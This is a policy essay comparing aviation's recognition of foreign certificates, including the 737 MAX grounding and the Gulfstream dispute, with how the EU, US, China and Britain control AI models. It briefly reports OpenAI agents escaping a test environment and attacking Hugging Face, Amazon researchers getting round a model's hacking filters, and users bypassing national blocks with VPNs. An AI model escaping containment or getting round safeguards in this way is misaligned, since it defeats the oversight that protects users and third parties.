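The FAA and EASA can keep their lists of safety emphasis items short because their codes are similar. Paragraph 25.671 covers flight controls in both. Much of the European code is based on American regulations, and engineers on both sides have worked for decades to align the two. The remaining disagreements concern matters such as glass fragments and the light source in an exit sign. AI evaluators have no shared code. Two competent teams can test the same model for help with pathogens and reach different conclusions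 because one tried harder to get around its refusals. If thirty states drew up such lists for AI now, most would have to include nearly every dangerous capability, and validation would take about as much work as a full examination.

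## When recognition is refused or withdrawn: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Gulfstream dispute

A state that accepts foreign approvals needs a way to stop accepting them. It may use that power because it thinks a product is dangerous, or because it wants something from another government. Aviation has a recent example of each. In March 2019, after two crashes, authorities around the world withdrew their acceptance of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to "decertify" Canadian-built aircraft until Canada approved four American business jets. Canada's delay in approving those jets is harder to classify, because it had a technical explanation but also favoured a Canadian manufacturer.

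### What the American certificate missed

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), written by independent experts who assessed Boeing's redesign, identifies the automated flight control system as an area of interest in both accidents.

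The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to lift the nose. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots' manual had not explained the system. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

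The FAA asked a panel from nine foreign authorities and NASA to review, with its own staff, how it had certified the system. Bellamy (2019) lists China, Indonesia, Canada and the EU among the participants. The panel found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had too small a role in the work to assess it properly. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and the panel found that the Boeing employees who did this work had been under "undue pressures".

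Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it on 27 March after a narrower review that ran alongside the American one. Canada followed later that year. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says the Canadian authorities had essentially rubber-stamped the certification, according to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026).

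Validating authorities learn which parts of a design need a closer look mostly from the home authority and the manufacturer. The FAA could hardly have pointed out a danger it had not understood, so other authorities missed it too. Likewise, if thirty states relied on one body's tests of an AI model and those tests missed a dangerous ability, all thirty would have the same false assurance.

### Three days in March 2019

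No major authority grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault. The following month, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of that estimate a year later, at a hearing in the US House of Representatives.

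Authorities moved much faster after the second crash.

| March 2019 | What authorities did |
|---|---|
| 11th | China orders its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia does the same. The FAA tells other authorities that the aircraft is still airworthy. |
| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia and the UK bar the aircraft. Several EU states follow, and then EASA suspends it across the EU. The FAA again says that it has no basis for a grounding. |
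| 13th | Hong Kong and New Zealand bar the aircraft, then Canada. The United States grounds it a few hours after Canada. |

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said on 12 March that no other authority had given the FAA data that would justify action. He was probably right. China and Singapore knew only that a new type of aircraft had crashed shortly after take-off twice in under five months. On 13 March, Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA gave the same data and evidence from the crash site as reasons for its own order.

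The FAA knew the aircraft best but was the last major authority to ground it. It required strong evidence before acting, but it was also judging its own earlier work and the best-selling product of an American company. If only the certifying authority had been able to withdraw approval, the MAX would have kept flying everywhere until 13 March, and perhaps longer, since it is unclear how long the FAA would have waited if other authorities had not grounded the aircraft first.

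Article 9 is the closest thing to a safeguard clause in the Chicago Convention. It lets a state temporarily restrict or prohibit flights over its territory in the interest of public safety, with immediate effect, provided that it treats the aircraft of all other states alike. It does not require the state to present evidence or set a time limit.

### Separate terms for the aircraft's return

In April 2019 EASA gave the FAA four conditions for letting the MAX fly in Europe again. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA. It would also review the design beyond MCAS. Investigators would have to understand both accidents well enough, and pilots would need adequate training. Canadian and European pilots flew their own tests of the modified aircraft in August and September 2020.

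The FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It required software that compares both sensors, responds only once to each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. It also required wiring changes and flight simulator training. Brazil accepted the American terms a week later.

Canada allowed 737 MAX flights from 20 January 2021 and EASA from 27 January, each on its own terms. Both let pilots silence the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, if a faulty sensor has set it off. The FAA had not included this procedure. EASA also prohibited autopilot use for certain high-precision landings until it had more evidence. At EASA's request, Boeing agreed to develop another source of data on the wing's angle as a longer-term improvement.

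These differences are small. After nearly two years of separate work, the European and Canadian authorities accepted almost everything the FAA had accepted. But EASA's broader review gave European governments a reason for confidence that another American certificate could not have given them, and the stick shaker procedure was an improvement for pilots dealing with a false alarm.

China was the first country to ground the MAX and the last large market to readmit it. Its aviation authority approved the design changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Many people in the industry suspected that trade tension with Washington had prolonged the delay. If so, a suspension that began for good safety reasons continued partly because of trade, and China never had to disclose when its reasons changed.

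Validation became slower for other aircraft too. Telegraph India reports that European regulators delayed endorsing some American certification decisions and pressed for more design changes, causing friction with the FAA. In the United States, a December 2020 law tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who certify on its behalf. Gradek says that Canadian officials now want to go through American aircraft "like a fine-tooth comb". Part of the Gulfstream dispute follows from this closer scrutiny.

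### Canada's delay over four Gulfstream jets

Gulfstream, an American company owned by the defence group General Dynamics, makes large business jets and competes mainly with Bombardier of Montreal. The FAA certified Gulfstream's G500 in 2018, G600 in 2019, G700 in 2024 and G800 in 2025. EASA had certified all four by April 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. At the start of 2026 Canada had approved none of them.

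Gradek attributes the delay mainly to ice in the fuel system. In January 2008, such ice restricted the fuel flow in a Boeing 777, which lost thrust in both engines and landed short of the runway at Heathrow. Gulfstream planned to use calculations to show that the G700 and G800 could cope with ice, as it had for earlier aircraft. It then found that the calculations did not account for the routing of the fuel system, and that it would need a full-scale test rig.

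The FAA certified the two jets anyway, under a temporary exemption granted in January 2024. JustHelicopters' *FAA extends Gulfstream G700 G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026* sets out the terms. Gulfstream must finish its tests and show full compliance by 31 December 2026, and send the FAA a progress report at least every three months. Owners may not fly the jets after that date if the design does not comply. Gulfstream supported its request by pointing to similar jets that had flown more than 750,000 hours with no loss of thrust attributed to fuel icing.

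Canada could reasonably hesitate to accept an aircraft that the FAA itself had approved only on condition of further tests. This explanation is weaker for the G500 and G600, which the exemption does not cover. Canada may have had the same doubt about the calculations behind those older jets, but that is only an inference. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026), on an aviation blog, points to a different open question about them, which is how they operate without normal electrical power. Canada issued a special condition on this in December 2025, seven weeks before Trump's threat, so officials were evidently still working on the file. Gradek also mentions retirements and staff transfers at Transport Canada, the department that certifies aircraft.

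The American complaint also has merit. Canada took more than seven years to accept the G500 after the FAA approved it, although EASA had accepted it in the meantime. The delay benefited Bombardier, which employs thousands of Canadians. Transport Canada said little publicly about what it wanted from Gulfstream. In January, AVBrief's *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification* could only suggest fuel icing as a possible reason.

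Britain had already dealt with the same gap more openly. In June 2024 its aviation regulator, the CAA, published *Fuel Feed Icing Threat* (2024) for public comment. The paper explains the missing test, lists the evidence that Gulfstream could already offer, and proposes to accept the aircraft for three years, provided that mechanics drain the fuel sumps at least every ten days to check for water. Rivals, passengers and foreign governments could read what the regulator doubted and what would satisfy it.

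### The threat to decertify Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets "and all Aircraft made in Canada" until Canada certified the four Gulfstreams, and threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft if it did not. More than 5,400 Canadian-built planes and helicopters were on the American register. They included 648 regional jets scheduled for more than 2,600 flights a day, according to Maruf and Isidore in *Trump says he’s decertifying Canada-made aircraft and threatens 50% tariffs*. The White House soon said the threat covered only new aircraft.

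It was not clear that Trump could do this, and the FAA issued no order. Telegraph India reported that the FAA does not appear to have the power to revoke a certificate for economic reasons, because its rules allow revocation only for safety. Airline officials warned that if the United States could do it, other countries would gain a powerful weapon. Richard Aboulafia, an American aerospace analyst, said that no president had ever decertified jets directly and called the use of aircraft safety in a trade war "an incredibly bad idea".

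Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said on 3 February that he did not interfere in certification. His department said that day that it wanted to protect safety "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). A week later the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said he thought the two sides had resolved the issues. Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, 25 days after the threat. The American exemption on fuel icing still had ten months to run, according to Narcity's *Canada just approved US-made jets under threat of massive new tariffs*.

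MacKinnon denied that pressure had produced the approvals and said Gulfstream had already submitted its applications. Gradek thinks Trump's threat changed Canada's position. The December special condition supports MacKinnon's account for the two older jets. The timing of the G700 and G800 approvals is hard to explain without the threat, because the tests Canada was supposedly waiting for were still due. Either Canada had held the jets back for a weaker reason than it gave, or it accepted a risk it had previously refused, and when a regulator gives way under pressure, people can't be sure which.

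The approvals did not end the dispute. After trade talks between the two countries collapsed in August, Trump wrote on the 25th that Canada had refused to certify Gulfstreams for ten years until he got involved. The FAA had certified the oldest of the four jets less than eight years before Canada accepted it. On 7 September he said that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States unless it built its aircraft there, and that Canada had blocked Gulfstream, although Canada had approved all four jets in February. The White House did not say how he would stop deliveries of aircraft that the FAA had approved, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says Canada's Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026).

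Trump dropped the idea on 19 October in Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier employs 1,500 people. The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026) reports that he said he no longer saw Bombardier as a purely Canadian company and did not want to hurt it. Kansas was contested in the approaching midterm elections.

Meanwhile, the ordinary safety system kept working. In June the FAA (2026) issued an emergency directive on the G700 and G800, after inspectors found badly fitted engine struts that could let an engine separate in flight. Neither Canada's long review nor a quicker one would have found the fault, because it came from later work on individual aircraft. Countries that have accepted a foreign design depend on the home authority to report such faults, even when trade relations are poor.

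### Telling safety from leverage

The best evidence of a government's motive for refusing recognition is usually the condition it sets for ending the refusal. Boeing could end the grounding of the MAX by correcting the software and training the pilots, and all four of EASA's conditions concerned the aircraft, the accidents or the crews. Trump's condition in January was a Canadian government decision about another company's product, so Bombardier could not satisfy him by changing its jets. The White House also exempted the Canadian aircraft already in service, which would make no sense if the design were dangerous.

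An AI treaty could therefore require any state that suspends a model to name the defect and say what change or evidence would end the suspension. It could also prohibit conditions unrelated to the model. A government with a trade grievance could still impose tariffs if its other agreements allowed them, but it could not present the grievance as a safety finding.

This would not stop a government from using a genuine flaw as a pretext. That would be easier with AI than with aircraft, because determined testers can get round the refusals of most models, so a state could nearly always find a flaw. A rule of equal treatment, like the one in Article 9, would make the pretext harder to use, because a state that suspended a foreign model for a weakness would have to test its own developers' models for the same weakness and publish both results.

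### Who may invoke the clause, and on what evidence

Politicians need not be kept out of suspensions altogether. Trump announced the American grounding of the MAX in 2019, a minister announced Canada's, and both decisions were sound. In both cases, unlike the threat of 2026, the aviation authority issued a formal order with safety reasons. Under American law, the FAA can revoke a certificate only if it finds that safety requires it, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. An AI treaty could similarly let any government announce a suspension but give it legal effect only once a designated safety authority has signed the reasons.

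Most of the governments that barred the MAX had not examined MCAS, and some followed others. An AI treaty could likewise allow a state without examiners to base its suspension on another member's published findings, and to keep the suspension in force for as long as that member keeps its own. Otherwise, only the richer members could use the suspension clause.

The FAA's demand for data in March 2019 shows the danger of requiring too much evidence before grounding an aircraft. An unnecessary grounding costs airlines money, but waiting too long can lead to another fatal crash. Two similar crashes were enough to justify grounding the 737 MAX for a few days, although they did not prove that the design was at fault. World Trade Organization rules on food safety similarly let a state act provisionally on the information it has when the science is insufficient, but the state must then seek better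 evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

For AI, the equivalent of the two crashes might be two serious incidents in which the same model helped attackers break into hospital networks. Any state should be able to suspend access to the online service after such incidents while investigators examine the logs. To extend the suspension, the state should have to meet a higher standard, such as showing that the model's safeguards failed and that the developer has not fixed them. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the treaty would need to make it hand over the logs. The treaty would also need to make the home authority disclose any warnings of its own, since foreign governments would have found the FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes very useful in December 2018.

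### How long a suspension lasts, and who reviews it

Time limits matter more for AI than for aircraft, because developers replace their models so quickly. The MAX was still valuable after 20 months on the ground, and Boeing went on to sell thousands. A government could hurt a foreign AI developer with only a few months of delay at the right moment. A suspension could lapse after, say, 30 days unless the authority renewed it with new reasons, and each renewal could require stronger evidence than the last. Under such a rule, China would have had to explain in public why it still considered the MAX unsafe in 2022.

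Approval delays need a limit too. Canada never formally refused the G500, so Gulfstream had no refusal to contest. A treaty could give each state a fixed period to approve a model or publish its objection. A state that had not finished its own tests by then could follow the British example and accept the model for a limited period on conditions, such as keeping it from running code until the tests were complete. Temporary acceptance would work only for models on the developer's own servers, not for those with published weights.

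Neither aviation case had a neutral reviewer at the time. The FAA itself convened the panel on MCAS, which reported seven months after the second crash and could only recommend changes. Canada and the United States had no neutral body to ask whether the icing concern justified the delay. The threat against Bombardier ended because Trump changed his mind about jobs in Kansas.

An AI treaty could appoint a standing panel of technical experts and exclude those from the developer's home state and the state that imposed the suspension. The panel would need to report within weeks, considering both the evidence the suspending authority had when it acted and anything found since. It should also hear complaints from states that think a certifying authority has wrongly refused to act, as the FAA did in March 2019 when it insisted that the MAX could keep flying.

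## How states control the entry of AI models now, and how well it works

In late 2026, frontier models reach most countries without official approval. Of China, the EU, the United States and Britain, only China has officials examine a service before the public can use it. The EU supervises models after release, the American government asks developers to let it see models before release, and Britain tests the models that developers choose to submit. None of the four has to give any weight to another's findings.

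### The EU: one supervisor and no approval

The EU's AI Act separates general-purpose models from the products that companies build on them. For the models, its section on *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring* gives the European Commission "exclusive powers", which the Commission exercises through its AI Office. The 27 member states therefore share one supervisor, much as they share one expert committee for new medicines, but the Commission does not approve models before release. The developer of a frontier model has to notify the Commission, have outside experts test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but it decides when to release the model.

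These duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, adds that a developer can be fined just for refusing information or blocking an evaluation. Before August the Commission had less leverage. It spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed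 in June.

The Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93* of the Act, which allows it to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission cannot cut off European users itself, so it depends on the developer to do so, and on the threat of a fine if the developer refuses. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice. If a dialogue leads the developer to offer commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law.

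Accidents during model testing led to the first test of these powers. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then took the milder step of asking the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored released models. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always starts by requesting information, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI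 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

It isn't settled whether the Act covers such incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a broader reading from a Commission official, who said the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. A developer may well contest the official's reading in court.

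In November several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use every measure up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months is too short a time to call the powers a failure. But if the Commission removed an American model, it could expect trade retaliation, as Canada found over Gulfstream. Trump had already threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July.

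National authorities will supervise most "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The EU's summer amendments postponed the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A national data protection authority can also order a developer to stop processing its residents' data, which may amount to a ban on the service. Italy has done this twice. So developers can still face separate national decisions on whether they can operate in each state, even though the model has one supervisor.

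### The United States: an early look by agreement

No federal law governs the release of AI models in the United States. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order (14409) that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

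Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI policy consultant, lists what a developer or customer cannot find out: which models the framework covers, when the 30 days start and what happens when they end, who gets early access, how to appeal, and what the public will learn. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it offered the model only to a limited group for two weeks. About 100 organisations have this kind of early access, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

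De Mooy doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, since developers have probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than cooperating. The arrangement is therefore hard to place on the scale of approval forms, because the government has no legal right to refuse a release, but a developer that ignored its objections would be taking a serious risk.

The secrecy also limits what other countries could do with the results. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments. Some secrecy is good testing practice. The government's civilian testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked with Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the testers hold the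 data back so that developers cannot train their models on it. But a regulator in Kenya that receives only a score has to trust the people who set the questions, whereas aviation authorities can ask each other for the complete file.

Foreign developers do not need federal approval either. The government has powers it could use, such as the one under which the Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky in 2024, but it has not used them to check foreign models in general. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes two bills before Congress that would go further. One would keep Chinese models with published weights off government devices. The other, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release or after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible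 extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

### Three American states and a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires approval before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the California law as relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while giving the state ways to check. All three laws let a developer satisfy a state duty by complying with a federal one, a small example of one government recognising compliance with another's rules on AI.

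Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's note, explains how the clauses work. A state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or piece of guidance that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirement, or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that standard, and failing to do so also breaks state law.

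Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours, and California's agency accepted the rule as equivalent to the state's own. A developer could then send one report to the federal government without preparing another for California. If it sent no report, California could still penalise it. In California and New York, the clause that allows this covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. Illinois would also accept federal rules on developers' safety frameworks and on independent audits.

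The Illinois clause differs from the mutual recognition of medicines in a way that treaty drafters might find useful. A Portuguese agency has to accept the Dutch assessment of a particular tablet. Illinois officials accept a standard once, after comparing it with their own, without having to accept anyone else's judgment of a particular model, and they can still punish a company that falls short of the standard. Incident reporting is also an easy place to start, because two governments that want the same information lose little by sharing a form.

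The clauses have not yet been put into practice. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier models, and New York's act does not take effect until January 2027. The August framework would be a poor candidate for recognition, because state officials haven't seen it and so can hardly judge whether it is equivalent to their own rules.

### China: assessment before a public launch

China comes closest to requiring national approval before entry. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists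 of the services that have completed this process.

The tests mix safety with censorship. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, listed 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The second limit is sensible, because without it a model that refused everything would pass.

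By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Another 105 applications had only registered with the regulator's local office, a lighter route for products that call on a model already on the list. In practice, then, the system already separates approving a model from approving a service built on it.

American chatbots are missing from the Chinese market because Chinese authorities block them and because OpenAI and Anthropic decline to serve China. The measures also provide for technical action against foreign services that break the rules. Apple puts ChatGPT into its iPhones elsewhere but needed a local partner in China, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen his company. Even if an international body found that a model was secure and gave little help with pathogens, the model could still fail the Chinese assessment, much of which concerns politics.

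### Britain: testing by consent

Britain has no law on the release of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has become one of the most respected testers in the world, but it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Developers of major models had always agreed until Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, as Mondaq reported in September. The article gives no reason for the decision.

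Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a new AI law that would establish the Institute in statute. OpenAI has also suggested that the Institute should have a central role in any new British regime. A statutory right to test models would give Britain powers close to the EU's, and Britain has the better testing team. Until then, the British public depends on developers' goodwill, as would any other government that relied on British test results.

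Most countries have even less. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents.

### Getting round a national refusal

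A government that refuses a model usually cannot remove it from the country, so it orders the developer to stop serving people there. The developer then blocks requests by location. Each request carries an internet address, commercial databases match addresses to countries, and the server turns away requests from blocked countries. Location blocking is quick and inexpensive to set up, and it stops people who don't try to get around it.

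Users can get around blocking by country with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country so that the developer sees that computer's address. Developers can block the addresses of known VPN services, but the services change them, and blocking all VPNs would also shut out people who use a company VPN to work from home.

Account checks are harder to get past. A developer can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document from an approved country. When Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU, it checked both the phone's location and the country of the owner's account, and blocked the features only if both were in the EU. But stricter checks require millions of people to hand over identity documents to keep out a few.

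Resale is a bigger gap. A developer sells API access to thousands of companies, which build their own applications. If a company in a country that approved the model offers its application in a state that refused it, the developer sees only the company's requests and doesn't know who typed them. Cloud providers also sell the same models under their own contracts. None of these controls applies to models whose weights have been published.

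The best evidence of how hard it is to block access to a model comes from developers that want the block to work. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by entities in countries it does not serve. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. Resellers running large numbers of accounts had supplied some of the access. Anthropic's figures concern its competitors and deserve some caution, but the company had little reason to exaggerate how badly its checks had failed.

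A refusal works much better on institutions than on individuals. A hospital, bank or school needs a contract, an invoice and usually an insurer, and it won't ask its staff to use a VPN to reach a prohibited service. An order to the developer would therefore largely keep clinics from basing diagnoses on a bad model, but it would do almost nothing to stop criminals from using the model to break into computers.

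Governments can also act on the companies between the developer and the user. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Regulators can reach app stores more easily than the makers of these apps, which are often small and hard to find. This approach suits apps better than chatbots that people use through a browser.

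### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy is the best-studied example. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing among other things the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian addresses within a day or so. It restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and new information about how it used personal data.

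The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of the sudden ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in the Italians' output with the change in the others' over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or slow week. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

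To study how people got around the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a group of other countries whose combined data had resembled Italy's before the ban. After the ban, Google searches for tools that bypass blocks rose significantly in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this to mean that people quickly found ways around the block, and lost a couple of days' work while looking for them.

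The study supports this less firmly than its abstract suggests. A search for a VPN does not prove that someone then used one to open ChatGPT, and only OpenAI could have seen whether they did. Programmers are also better than most people at getting round a block. Later work cast doubt on the 50% figure too. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. If the ban had halved output across the profession, this larger sample should have shown it. The evidence still shows that many Italians looked for a way round the ban within days.

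Some users in Italy did not need to hide their location. Microsoft's Bing search engine, which included a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, stayed available there, and an Italian developer launched PizzaGPT, a ChatGPT imitation that ran on OpenAI's API. The order concerned how OpenAI handled personal data on its own website, so its models remained available in Italy through other services.

### DeepSeek, and what companies withhold from Europe

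Later restrictions have been studied less, but the lessons are similar. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that became one of the most downloaded apps in the world, and published the weights of the model behind it. Italy's data protection authority asked how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February on the regulator's recommendation and resumed them in late April, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

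All these measures targeted the DeepSeek app, which sent users' data to China. None could restrict access to the model's weights. Microsoft barred its employees from using the app but offered the model to customers on its cloud, after testing and modifying it. That is a good outcome for a government that objects to where the data goes, but the measures would have achieved nothing for one that objected to the model's abilities.

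Companies also keep products out of a market when no regulator has refused them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in the spring of 2023 but not in the EU. It delayed the EU launch again after the Irish data regulator asked for more information, and opened the service there in July. Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, barred people and companies in the EU from using the versions that can interpret images, but let them use products that others had built on those versions.

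Europeans could still find copies of the Llama files, so the licence mainly restrained firms that were careful about legal compliance. Google and Apple delayed their EU launches for months, although the EU had not refused anything. A country smaller than the EU might wait longer. If a government keeps its own approval, developers may launch elsewhere first because of the extra questions, leaving its citizens to go without or use a VPN.

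### Eighteen days in June 2026

When one state refuses a model, some people there can still use it because it is running in other countries. When the developer's home government orders the developer to switch a model off, as happened in June 2026, users have no other server to reach.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong filters against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's filters, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the US Treasury secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence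 to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an order that ruled out creating a licensing requirement for new models under its own terms.

The order did not cover American citizens, but they lost access too. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. If the order had covered only people outside the country, Anthropic could have blocked users by location, though some would have got around the block, and kept its American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

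| Who lost access | Did the order bar them? | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5, abroad or in the United States | Yes | 1 July |
| American users of Fable 5 | No | 1 July |
| American organisations using Mythos 5 | Only their foreign staff | For some, after government approval on 26 June |
| Foreign organisations using Mythos 5 | Yes | Still under discussion on 30 June |
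| Anthropic's own foreign employees | Yes | Anthropic gave no separate date |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic announced that day that access to Mythos 5 was back, but did not list the partners who had regained it.

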